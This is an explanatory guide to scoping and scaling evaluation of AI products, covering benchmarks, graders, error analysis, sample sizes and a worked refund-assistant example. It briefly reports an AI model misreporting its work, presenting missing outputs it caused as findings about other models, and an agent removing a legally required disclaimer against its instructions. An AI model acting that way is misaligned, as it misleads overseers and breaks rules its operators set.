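# How to scope and scale the evaluation of AI products over their lifecycle

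## What it means to evaluate an AI product

An AI product is software that relies on an AI model for part of its work. Examples are a chatbot that answers employees' questions, a program that turns a doctor's dictation into a clinical report, and an agent (a program in which the model carries out a series of steps on its own) that sorts fault reports for engineers. The model is usually a large language model (LLM) that another company trained and that the product team pays to use over the internet. The team adds a prompt (standing instructions to the model), records and documents for the model to draw on, tools for it to operate (such as a payment system), and ordinary code. Product evaluation means measuring whether the model and these other parts together do the product's job.

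Testers of conventional software can often write down the correct output for each input and let a program compare the two. This only partly works for an LLM, because the same request may produce different answers each time, and several differently worded answers may all be acceptable. Someone has to judge their quality, which takes time and money, so a team must decide what to test first, how much testing is enough and when to do more.

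Suppose an online shop builds a support assistant. The first version reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and the refund policy, and drafts a refund for staff to approve. A later version issues the refund itself.

### Model benchmarks and product evaluation

A benchmark is a set of tasks that many developers run on many models to compare them. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of product teams, calls such testing model-level evaluation and distinguishes it from product-level evaluation, which covers the model, the interface and how people work with both. Several interviewees used public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none reported running a general benchmark suite to evaluate the product itself.

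Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured how far the two kinds of result can diverge. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the index, a record at the time. The model shares the top of the ranking with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch also tried six models, including these two, on tasks from its own daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

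Epoch's October round, which used earlier models, shows the method most clearly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each model had about as much context as a new hire would get, a workspace and a Google account, and made one attempt per task without human help. The score was the share of criteria met on the list Epoch would use to assess an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that a task with this score has still failed, because a person must find and repair each fault. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about those models'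 abilities. An automatic grader that looks only for a final answer would probably miss this kind of error.

Benchmark scores overstate how much useful work a model can do. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmark designers often calibrate against earlier models rather than people and favour tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train a model to the test. A single overall score also hides differences that matter to a particular buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167).

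Hand grading, however, keeps tests small. With 11 equally weighted tasks, failing one outright instead of fully succeeding lowers the average by nine points, so a gap of a few points between two models would mean little.

Epoch asked whether models could do its staff's jobs, but a product also includes the software around the model, which affects the results. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business and tested four commercial agent products on them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 inside Claude Code and 53.45 inside Codex. A team that changes the tools or code around a model therefore has a different product to test, even if the model stays the same.

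### Cases, graders and traces

A *case* is one test input together with the criteria for success. In the shop's example, a customer writes 34 days after delivery that a kettle arrived cracked. The assistant should draft a full refund under the damage rule and not apply the 30-day limit for changes of mind. A *test set* is a fixed, versioned collection of cases that the team runs repeatedly so that it can compare this week's result with last week's.

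A *grader* is whatever decides if a case passes. Code can grade part of the kettle case by comparing the drafted amount with the price on the order. Code is bad at judging whether the reply explains the decision politely, so a support supervisor could judge that instead. Once there are too many replies for the supervisor to read, the shop can use an *LLM judge*, a language model that receives the reply and a written question, such as "Does the reply give the reason for the decision?", and returns pass or fail. LLM judges make mistakes too, so before relying on one, the shop would have the supervisor label a sample of the same replies and count how often the two agree.

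A *trace* is the full record of one session, including messages, tool calls and retrieved data. If the assistant wrongly refuses the kettle refund, the team can see the error in the reply, but only the trace may show that the assistant had retrieved last year's policy. That fault is in the shop's documents, and rewording the prompt may not fix it.

*Offline evaluation* tests the product on stored cases, without users. For example, the shop replays 50 old complaints overnight before it changes the prompt. *Online evaluation* measures live use, such as how often the shop's staff change the amount in a draft before they approve it. Offline tests are repeatable and their bad answers don't reach customers, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to store. Live use includes other situations, but its errors can affect real people and its signals are often hard to interpret. One of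 van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on legal document analysis, got little from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because legal research can go wrong in several specific ways and the ratings didn't show which had occurred.

### Scope, scale and rigor

A manager who asks for "more testing" could mean wider scope, larger scale or more rigor, and these cost different amounts. Scope is the range of behaviours that the tests cover. A shop that tests only cases of damaged goods has a narrow scope, however many of those cases it runs. It widens the scope by adding late returns, gifts, and customers who claim twice for one order. Scale is how many cases the team runs and how often, such as 40 once before release or 400 every night. Rigor is how demanding the checking is. It overlaps with scale because it depends partly on the number of cases, but it also depends on how strict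 the method is, whether the checker is independent of the maker, and what records the team keeps.

An evaluation can have scope, scale or rigor without the others. One with five thousand cases and an LLM judge that nobody has compared with human labels has large scale but little rigor. Epoch's 11 tasks, which people graded by hand against a standard for staff, are closer to small scale and high rigor. Neither more cases nor stricter grading helps with behaviour outside the scope. For example, if no case includes a customer who claims twice, the shop learns nothing about double refunds.

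### Stage and possible harm

How much of each a team needs could depend on the product's stage: prototype, internal pilot, limited release, general release or mature operation. There are good reasons to put more effort into evaluation at later stages. A prototype may change so much in a week that carefully built test cases go out of date, and its makers do not yet know how it tends to fail. A product with a hundred thousand users has behaviour worth protecting, real requests to turn into test cases, and more people a fault could affect.

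How much evaluation a product needs could also depend on the harm an error might do. One engineer told van der Maden and colleagues that evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". Another, who worked on a healthcare speech system, said that a single wrong word can negate the rest of a clinical report. This can happen on the first day a clinician relies on a prototype as well as five years later.

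A product's stage and the harm it can do often increase together, which makes them easy to confuse. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) describes teams that said they release agents inside the company first, because errors do less harm there and people who can correct them are close by. But a product's stage doesn't determine how much harm it can do. A two-week-old prototype with live access to the shop's payment account could pay out thousands in wrong refunds over a weekend. A feature that suggests subject lines for support emails may have served millions of customers and still do nothing worse than suggest a dull one.

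When the shop removes the approval step from the refund assistant, a wrong amount goes to a customer's bank account instead of a colleague's screen. The model and prompt may be unchanged and the product no less mature, so a team that based its testing on the product's stage alone would overlook the change. But if the team considered only potential harm, it would write elaborate tests for a dangerous prototype whose design it will discard next week, when cutting off the prototype's access to payments might take less work.

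### How teams evaluate now

Human checking is still the most common way to evaluate AI agents. Pan and colleagues studied agents from April to November 2025 through an online survey and interviews with 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and 6 with pilots. The survey received 306 responses, of which they analysed the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. 74% of respondents reported that experts, operators or end users validate outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could name more than one method.

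Those percentages come from few people. Every survey question was optional and 31 respondents answered this one, so 74% means 23 of them. Even in a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%, and this sample was not random. Pan and colleagues distributed the survey through professional networks and events such as a Berkeley summit on agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They advise against reading the figures as fixed rates. Several of the models that the interviewed teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are now generations old, and practice may have changed since then.

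"Human checking" also covers two activities. In development, experts help to write cases and validate responses. In live use, an engineer may approve each action that an agent proposes. Approval stops individual errors, but it produces no measurement unless someone records how often the engineer refuses and why.

Test sets, meaning curated collections of tasks with expected outputs, are much rarer. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had none. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one wrote its test set from scratch with expert labels and four drew on material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Test sets are rare partly because they can take a long time to build. Some teams in fields without public data needed months to collect and label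 examples. For other products, teams learn late whether an output was correct. For example, the mistakes of an agent that handles insurance approvals show up later as financial losses or as longer waits for patients who need approval.

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about what teams do in place of formal tests. They recruited participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, from organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. They identified ten practices. Four are ways of testing: user feedback (17 of the 19), expert review (15), automated tests (13) and "vibe checks" (12), in which a developer tries the product and forms an impression. Three concern design: extracting criteria from people's reactions, choosing metrics, and turning improvised methods into reusable ones. The other three are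 organisational tasks that rarely appear in papers on evaluation: agreeing on what words mean, documenting decisions, and arguing for time and money.

Only three of the 19 actively used LLM judges, compared with about half of Pan and colleagues' respondents. The difference may be due to sampling, since Pan and colleagues recruited at events for agent builders, or to the months between the two studies.

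Van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to LLMs that should be supported and made more systematic. They note that earlier studies, including one at Microsoft, found the same reliance on manual testing. This interpretation is plausible, but a shortage of time and staff would explain the evidence about as well. Eleven participants were trying to make their methods more systematic, and most had not got as far as they wanted. Interviews of this kind cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

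The more useful finding is that 17 of the 19 participants had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem termed the "results-actionability gap". One participant asked her colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness (whether the retrieved documents support the answers), and the best answer she got was that they would watch the trend. Some results are too vague to act on. When a tester called a chatbot patronising, the team could not tell whether to change its tone, persona or reply length. Other results are precise but have too many possible causes, since the fault may lie in the prompt, the retrieval step, the model or some combination of these. Narrow criteria and traces reduce this problem but do not remove it. A result such as "Refused a valid damage claim after retrieving last year's policy" gives a developer somewhere to start, unlike an overall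 mark of 4.6 out of ten.

Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products and found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improve their products. In 70.4% of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task, which leaves little independence, and 25.9% had no explicit criteria. With such a small sample, one company's answer shifts each figure by nearly four percentage points, and Lu and colleagues use the survey to argue for their own method of building benchmarks. Still, the low confidence is to be expected if most teams resemble those that Pan and colleagues interviewed, because a team without a test set can't run the same tests on the old and new models. Some of those teams kept older models in service alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break an agent whose prompts and tests they had fitted to the old model's behaviour.

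## What a first evaluation should contain

A minimal evaluation is the smallest one whose result could change a decision. For example, the shop's team might have to decide whether to let support staff use the assistant's drafts. If the team would go ahead whatever the score, an evaluation of any size is wasted effort. If 25 cases could reveal a fault that would make the team wait, 25 are enough to begin with. Another metric belongs in the first evaluation only if someone can name a result that would make the team act differently. A data scientist interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues chose measurements this way, keeping those "that I can actively do something to improve".

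### Informal checks

By this definition, trying the product for ten minutes is already useful. If a developer gives the assistant five complaints and it drafts a refund of twice the price for two of them, the developer can see without a test set that it isn't ready. Good replies would be weaker evidence that it is ready, because the developer chose the complaints and decided what counted as good only while reading each reply. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people "vibe-test" language models, describes users who likewise write prompts to suit their own tasks and judge the answers by personal criteria. Two colleagues may therefore disagree about a version simply because they tried different prompts.

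Many practitioners still recommend starting this way. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), teams get surprisingly far with manual testing, use of their own product and intuition. They run into trouble later, when users complain that the agent has got worse after a change and the team has no way to check. Drawing on their work at YouTube Ads, Bhateja and Bump argue in *How Evals and Prompts Shape Agent Behavior* (2026) for inspecting outputs by hand while the design may still change radically. A team that brings in many raters too soon has to keep recalibrating them as the agent changes.

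The computer scientist Andrew Ng more often sees the opposite mistake. In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, he writes that teams keep judging outputs by eye for too long because they think an automated evaluation needs 100 or 1,000 examples. He suggests starting with about five examples and a rough metric, then improving both. This is compatible with Bhateja and Bump's advice, since five stored cases are easy to throw away.

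To turn an impression into an evaluation, someone has to write down the inputs and what counts as a pass. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on law enforcement tools. He first prompted freely to learn what to look for, then generated more samples with different prompts, settings and models, collected them in a spreadsheet and asked users to rate them.

### The parts of a minimal evaluation

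A first evaluation needs a decision to inform, a list of unacceptable outcomes, cases drawn from real or expected failures, cases where the behaviour should not occur, a grader, a baseline and a record of versions.

Before the first run, the team should write down who will make the decision, what the options are and which result leads to which option. Otherwise scores accumulate and nobody acts on them. A team that sets the pass mark after seeing the score may also persuade itself to choose one the product has just reached. Bhateja and Bump advise making the launch rule explicit early. They add that unclear expectations leave many cases marked "unknown", which weakens the evidence for any decision.

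Unacceptable outcomes need their own list because an average can hide them. An assistant that handles 24 of 25 complaints well scores 96%, even if its reply to the other one includes a different customer's address. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues used system-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering. His team listed what must not happen, worked out the hazards that could lead to it, turned these into requirements and tied every test to a requirement. When a test failed, they knew which requirement the product had broken. Husain and Shankar, who teach a course on evaluation, describe a simpler version in their regularly updated FAQ, *AI Evals*. They suggest reporting one pass rate for checks that should block a release and another for faults the team can tolerate.

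A team that invents all its test cases will tend to test what its product already handles well. Anthropic recommends starting with the checks developers already do by hand, then turning to the bug tracker and the support queue. Each case should be clear enough that two experts working separately would give the same verdict. Anthropic also recommends a reference solution for each case, a known correct answer that should pass every grader. It proves that the task is possible, and if it fails, the problem is in the grader.

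A product without users has no real failures yet, so the team must work from expected ones. Husain and Shankar choose a few dimensions on which requests differ, write about 20 combinations by hand, and only then have a language model add combinations and turn each into a message. For the shop, the dimensions could be the reason for the complaint, the time since delivery and the customer's earlier claims, giving combinations such as "arrived broken, 34 days, second claim". Simply asking a model for "test questions" tends to produce bland, repetitive ones. Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, adds that the model should invent only the customers' messages and not the correct answers, or the test will contain the model's mistakes. Invented cases cannot show how common a fault is, and Husain and Shankar trust them least in fields such as medicine and law, where models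 miss details that matter.

A first evaluation should include cases where the behaviour should not occur, which are easy to forget. If every case in the shop's test set deserved a refund, an assistant that refunded everybody would get full marks. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. It revised both the prompt and the tests many times to keep Claude from searching too often or too rarely.

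A bad grader can make a good product look poor. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it was checking for "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed, but the researcher had also moved the model to a less restrictive program, so grading errors do not explain the whole gain. Anthropic recommends using code as the grader wherever possible. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, advises using a separate LLM judge for each quality and reports never having seen a single judge grade five to ten qualities well. Yan, Husain and Shankar all prefer pass or fail to marks from one to five, because people disagree about the difference between a three and a four.

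A first evaluation should include a baseline, because 20 passes out of 25 is hard to interpret alone. That score is progress if the previous version passed 12, but disappointing if staff get 24 right unaided. The baseline can be an earlier version, people doing the job without the product, or something very simple such as a fixed template. It also lets the team check the evaluation itself. Under Ng's test, the evaluation should score version A clearly higher than version B if a skilled person finds A much better, and give them similar scores if the person finds them about equal. If the scores don't match the person's judgment, the team should correct the evaluation before relying on it.

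Finally, the team should record which prompt, model, documents and test set produced each result. If the shop's score falls from 22 to 17, the cause could be a new prompt, an edit to the refund policy or an update by the model's provider, and without a record nobody can tell which. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) lists prompt versions and model identifiers among the minimum that any evaluation should keep. One reason is that adding generic rules to a prompt cut one small model's passes on a set of 30 document questions from 26 to 9.

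### Error analysis, step by step

Most of these parts depend on knowing how the product fails. Error analysis is the usual way to find out. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) describes it as follows.

1. Gather about 100 traces that cover different users and tasks. If there are no users yet, run real or invented requests through the product.
2. Have one person who knows the users well read at least 30 of them and write a free-text note on anything that seems wrong.
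3. Let an AI agent search the remaining traces for similar faults, and have the same person accept, reject or correct each suggestion.
4. Group the notes into failure modes and count how many traces fall into each.
5. Continue until new traces stop adding failure modes or changing the existing ones.

The order of the second and third steps matters. If the agent makes suggestions from the start, its guesses can bias the reader, who may then overlook faults that only someone who knows the product would notice.

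In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise concentrating at first on the earliest fault in a trace, because one early error often causes several later ones. They also recommend that the notes describe problems, leave their causes for later, and include faults that have nothing to do with the model. For example, if a support assistant says that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader should write that down even if the assistant has no way to fetch one. Many of the faults won't need a permanent test. If the prompt never asked for short replies, the team should add that request before building a grader for length.

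Husain's main example is Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for apartment rentals. The team wrote notes on dozens of conversations, used a language model to sort the notes into failure modes, and counted each mode in a spreadsheet. Three modes accounted for more than 60% of the problems: awkward conversation flow, missed hand-offs to a human, and rescheduling. The assistant correctly handled 33% of requests with relative dates, such as a tour "two weeks from now". The team built tests for the different kinds of date error, and the success rate rose to 95%.

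Husain worked on this project, and there was no comparison team that skipped the reading. Still, the example shows why the counts are useful, since a general "helpfulness" score would not have revealed the problem with dates. Husain describes other teams that celebrated a 10% rise in such a score while their users were still struggling with basic tasks. Ng's *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 1* also recommends error analysis and warns against trying quick fixes before finding the cause.

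### Whether to write tests or read outputs first

Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development" for AI agents, which resembles the programming practice of writing tests before code. The team writes test cases for a planned ability, then works on the agent until it passes them. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the agent should handle an unusual request, and writing the test case exposes the disagreement. A team that writes its cases later may have to reconstruct its criteria from a live system. Anthropic also builds features that depend on what models may be able to do in a few months. When a new model is released, rerunning tests that earlier models mostly failed quickly shows whether one of those features has become practical.

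Husain and Shankar disagree, answering "Generally no" in *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (2025), and the current version of *AI Evals* repeats that answer. They argue that a language model can fail in too many ways to predict, so a team that writes tests first will spend effort on faults that never occur. They make an exception when the team knows exactly what counts as success for a constraint, such as "never mention competitors".

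The best evidence for reading outputs first comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). In its experiment, nine practitioners used a tool that helped them write criteria and graders for a prompt that extracted names from 100 tweets. As they graded outputs, five of them both wanted to add criteria for kinds of error they hadn't foreseen and reinterpreted existing ones. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading anything said afterwards that "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first".

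The study was small and used an artificial task, and it is not independent of Husain and Shankar's advice, because Shankar worked on both. It also gives some support for writing criteria early, since eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the criteria a language model suggested matched what they wanted. Criteria written in advance can apparently make a good draft, even if they usually need revision.

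Some of the drift may also have come from participants lowering their standard to what the model could do. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that *most* of the extracted items be proper nouns. They may instead have understood the task better by then. The difference hardly matters for tweets, but a reviewer who has seen 30 slightly excessive refunds should not conclude that such amounts are acceptable.

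This suggests that the type of criterion should determine whether a team writes it before or after reading outputs. Firm limits follow from law, money or company policy and should not change to suit the model, so a team can and should write them down before it reads any output. For example, Bhateja and Bump's team had a legal requirement that its agent never remove a disclaimer from an advertisement. The team repeated the rule in the prompt and the agent seemed to obey, until in some unusual cases it detected a disclaimer and removed it anyway. The team could have written test cases for that rule on the first day. Criteria for tone, clarity and helpfulness are better written after someone has read real replies. Husain and Shankar give the example of a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as the policy requires. The team might notice how frustrating customers find the process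 only by reading the conversations.

In practice the two camps differ less than their slogans suggest. *Eval-driven agent development*, an Anthropic workshop by Becker (2026), starts with an agent that already works, but unreliably, and has participants write ten cases for it. Anthropic's guide recommends taking cases from real failures and reading transcripts. The difference is clearer in software. In *Claude's new auto eval tool* (2026), Husain describes trying an Anthropic plugin on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin proposed several possible failures and had him choose one to test before he had read any conversations. It then put four separate checks into one grader. Husain was still impressed by how many real problems it found, and the plugin's author said he would update it. A tool like this could help by suggesting what to look for, provided a person reads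 the conversations before deciding what to measure.

### What the published numbers count

Recommendations for the size of a first evaluation range from 5 to more than 200, mostly because the numbers refer to different things.

| Source | Number | What it counts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | about 5 | stored cases | a first rough score |
| Becker | 10 | stored cases | improving an unreliable agent |
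| Anthropic | 20–50 | stored cases from real failures | comparing early versions |
| *AI Evals* | 20–50 | outputs that one expert reads in 30 minutes | a check after each significant change |
| Husain and Shankar | about 100 | traces | finding failure modes |
| Husain and Shankar | 100–200 per failure mode | outputs with human labels | building and checking an LLM judge |
| Yan | over 200, with 50–100 failures | outputs with human labels | building and checking an LLM judge |
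| Commey | at least 100 | stored cases | an evaluation that others can inspect |

The two ranges of 20 to 50 match by coincidence. Anthropic means cases that a team stores, supplies with reference solutions and runs repeatedly, while Husain and Shankar mean outputs that an expert looks through after a change and need not keep. A team could sensibly do both in the same week.

The largest sample sizes are for checking graders. A code grader needs only a few passing and failing examples for each condition it checks. An LLM judge needs many more, and Husain and Shankar's lower figure of 100 is rather optimistic by their own standards. They put 40 to 45% of the labels in a set for improving the judge and the same share in a set for the final check, and they want at least 30 passes and 30 failures in each if possible. Each set then needs 60 labels, which requires at least 134 in total even at the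 45% share. Failures are also hard to collect. If one reply in ten has the fault, a team would have to read about 600 random replies to find the 60 failures for both sets. Yan gets more failures by running weaker models on the same inputs, since their natural mistakes resemble real ones better than faults that a strong model invents on request.

A first evaluation usually doesn't need an LLM judge. At Husain and Shankar's pace of 20 to 50 outputs in half an hour, a person can grade 25 replies in 15 to 38 minutes. Labelling 100 to 200 examples for a judge takes four to eight times as long and covers only one failure mode. A judge becomes worthwhile when the team reruns its tests often.

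Anthropic and Commey do disagree, because both count stored cases for an early product. Anthropic reasons that early changes have large effects, which a few cases can reveal, though not necessarily small ones. Commey's Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite is meant to let someone outside the team trace a decision back to the failure modes, cases, versions and evidence behind it. Its 100 examples should include unusual and hostile inputs, and a person should review a sample of the grading. Commey calls the thresholds starting points to adjust for risk and traffic. Husain and Shankar say that stored sets often grow to 100 or more as teams add confirmed failures. For a product that can do little harm, 20 to 50 cases is therefore a reasonable start and 100 a reasonable next target. A team that must justify its decision to a customer or regulator has reason to begin nearer 100.

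Commey also varies the contents by product type. If a product retrieves documents, the team should mark which document each case needs, include questions whose answers are not in the documents, and measure retrieval separately from the answer. Otherwise, the team cannot tell from the score whether a wrong reply came from a missing document or a misread one. For an agent that uses tools, Commey adds tasks with several steps, a success rate for each tool, test runs in a closed environment, and human review of irreversible actions.

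These numbers are rules of thumb from experience. Husain and Shankar call theirs "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

### The refund assistant's first evaluation

The shop sells household goods. The assistant's first version has no access to payments. For each email, it produces a decision (refund, no refund, ask for information, or pass to the supervisor), a refund amount and a draft reply. Staff check all three and issue any refund by hand.

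Under the policy, customers who change their minds can return unused goods within 30 days of delivery. If an item arrives damaged or develops a fault within a year, customers get back what they paid for it. The shop refunds the delivery charge only if the customer returns the whole order. Any new claim for an item the shop has already refunded goes to the supervisor.

The team must decide whether four support staff should use the drafts for two weeks. Before running anything, it writes down three unacceptable outcomes: a refund larger than the customer paid for the item, a second refund for the same item, and a reply that contains another customer's details. Staff might catch any of these, but people who approve drafts all day will miss some.

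Next, the team runs the prototype on 50 of last year's emails, and the support supervisor spends half an hour reading the results. The supervisor notices that when a customer gives two reasons, such as "it's scratched and I don't like the colour", the assistant applies the stricter rule and refuses. Nobody had predicted this. The team adds two such emails to the test set, which has 25 cases.

| Type of case | Cases | Grader |
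|---|---|---|
| Refund due: damage, a fault, or a return in time | 6 | Code compares the decision and amount with the reference |
| Refund not due: late or used returns | 5 | Code checks for "no refund"; the supervisor checks that the reply gives the right reason |
| Part of the order: discounts, delivery charges, one item of several | 4 | Code compares the amount to the cent |
| Item already refunded | 3 | Code checks for a zero amount and "pass to the supervisor"; the supervisor reads the reply |
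| Missing or contradictory facts | 3 | Code checks that there is no amount; the supervisor checks that the reply asks for the right fact |
| No refund requested, such as a late parcel | 2 | Code checks that there is no amount; the supervisor checks that the reply answers the question |
| Attempts to get too much money or someone else's data | 2 | Code checks the amount; the supervisor looks for private details |

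Ten of the 25 cases call for a refund. Twenty are real emails with the names changed. The team invents the other five, which cover repeat claims and attempted abuse, because it can't find enough examples in the mailbox. The supervisor writes the reference answers instead of copying what staff did at the time, since some of those decisions were wrong.

Here are two of the cases in full.

| | One faulty lamp of two | Toaster already refunded |
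|---|---|---|
| Email | "I ordered two lamps. One is fine but the other flickers, so I'd like my money back for that one. Order 20418." | "The toaster you sent has a broken lever. Please refund me. Order 19877." |
| Date of email | 20 May | 23 June |
| Order record | Two lamps at €40 each, 10% discount, €5 delivery, total paid €77. Delivered 6 May. No earlier refund. | One toaster at €45, free delivery. Delivered 2 June. Refund of €45 on 9 June for a broken lever. |
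| Reference decision | Refund €36.00 under the fault rule | Pass to the supervisor, €0 |
| Reference reply | "I'm sorry that one of your lamps flickers. The refund for it is €36, the price you paid after the discount. A colleague will confirm this shortly." | "I'm sorry about the toaster. Our records show a refund of €45 on 9 June. A colleague will check whether it reached you and write to you today." |
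| Code passes it if | The decision is "refund" and the amount is exactly €36.00 | The decision is "pass to the supervisor" and the amount is zero |
| Supervisor passes it if | The reply gives the amount and does not claim that the money is already on its way | The reply mentions the earlier refund and does not accuse the customer of cheating |

In the lamp case, an answer of €40 means the product ignored the discount, €41 means it added the delivery charge to the discounted price, and €77 means it refunded the whole order. In the toaster case, the customer may be honest, because the first payment may never have arrived.

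Without the assistant, staff take about five minutes per email, which is the baseline. Checking a good draft takes two minutes. A bad draft takes seven, because staff spend two minutes checking it and then five writing the reply from scratch. If a share *p* of the drafts is good, the average time per email is 2*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 − 5*p* minutes. At 40% good drafts, the average is five minutes, so the assistant saves no time. At 80%, it is three minutes, a saving the team considers worth the trouble of a pilot.

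Any unacceptable outcome postpones the pilot. Otherwise, the pilot starts if at least 20 of the 25 cases pass every check. If fewer than 20 pass, the team fixes the most common failure and runs the set again.

Suppose the assistant passes 21 of 25 cases in the first run. In one of the four failures, it refuses without giving a reason, and in another it asks for a photo that the customer had already attached. In the other two, it doesn't account for a discount and offers more than the customer paid, so the pilot has to wait even though the score is above the pass mark. The traces show that the assistant read the discount correctly but got the sum wrong. The team has ordinary code calculate the amount, records the new version and reruns all 25 cases. It also adds three more emails about discounted orders, because it designed the repair around the two that failed.

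## What a small test set can and cannot show

Anthropic argues that a few dozen cases are enough to start with because early changes have large effects. The argument also depends on the cases resembling real use and the grader being reliable, and any of these three premises can be false.

How much a failure matters depends on whether the team wants to use the test set to find failures, compare two versions, or certify that the product fails no more often than a stated limit. A few dozen cases are good for finding failures and can reveal a large difference between versions, but they are far too few to certify a low failure rate.

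### Finding failures

A small random sample reveals common faults but usually misses rare ones. If a fault affects a share *r* of requests, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* randomly chosen requests is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 25 requests, the chance is over 99% for a fault that affects one request in five, 72% for one in 20, and 22% for one in 100.

Choosing cases by hand avoids much of this problem. Suppose one in 100 emails to the shop is a second claim for an item it has already refunded. A random sample of 25 emails would contain no such claim 78% of the time, so the shop adds three such claims to its test set. If the assistant pays even one of them, the shop knows the fault exists without needing statistics.

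But the overall score then no longer estimates how well the product does in live use. Second claims make up 12% of the shop's test set but only 1% of its mail. An assistant that failed on all second claims and handled everything else perfectly would score 88% on the test set and get 99% of real emails right. The score can also be too high. Once the team has fixed every fault that its stored cases revealed, the assistant will probably do better on those cases than on emails the team has never seen.

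### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old version of a product would pass a share *p*₁ of all requests and the new version a share *p*₂. On any test set, each version's score differs from its true rate by luck, so the team needs enough cases to tell a real improvement from a lucky one. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The chance of detecting a real difference is the *power* of the test. If each version runs on its own random cases, each needs about

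*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

cases, where 7.85 follows from the two conventions. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% takes about 36 cases per version. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes about 900.

Anthropic's premise about large effects therefore holds for only some repairs. When Nurture Boss's success rate on relative dates went from 33% to 95%, a dozen cases per version would almost certainly have been enough to show the change. A product that already passes 80% of its cases has less room to improve, and most changes will change its pass rate by only a few points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example with a three-point difference between two models and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. This is compatible with Anthropic's advice, which concerns larger effects.

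A team can use fewer cases if it runs both versions on the same ones. An unusually hard set then lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels out in the comparison. How many fewer cases the team needs depends on how many results change between versions. If the new version fixes a share *f* of the cases and breaks a share *b*, the team needs about 7.85 × [*f* + *b* − (*f* − *b*)²] / (*f* − *b*)² cases.

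| True change in pass rate | Different cases for each version | Same cases, new version breaks 5% | Same cases, new version breaks none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 36 per version | 28 | 19 |
| 80% to 90% | about 200 per version | 150 | 71 |
| 80% to 85% | about 900 per version | about 460 | 150 |

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied an equivalent formula to 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. Using the same questions for both models reduced the number needed by a factor of 2.15 in the median comparison. Kotawala also warns about the shortcut of multiplying a sample size meant for separate samples by one minus the correlation between the two versions' results. If the original sample size allows for the variation of only one version, the answer is about half what it should be. In Kotawala's example, a team comparing rates of 60% and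 65% would plan for 515 cases when it needs 1,028.

McNemar's test, the usual way to analyse such a comparison after the run, uses only the cases whose result changed. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a repair as a breakage. Suppose the shop's old prompt passes 17 of 25 cases and a new one passes 21, fixing five and breaking one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 22% of the time. For 15 to 100 cases, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the "mid-p" version of the test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. Here it gives 12.5%. If the new prompt had fixed five cases and broken none, the mid-p figure would be 3%, below the conventional 5% threshold.

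A figure of 12.5% doesn't mean the prompts are equally good. The Bonett–Price method, which Arawjo recommends for estimating the size of such a difference, gives a plausible range for the new prompt of 5 points worse to 35 points better. The shop might reasonably adopt the new prompt anyway, since it is probably better and the change is easy to undo.

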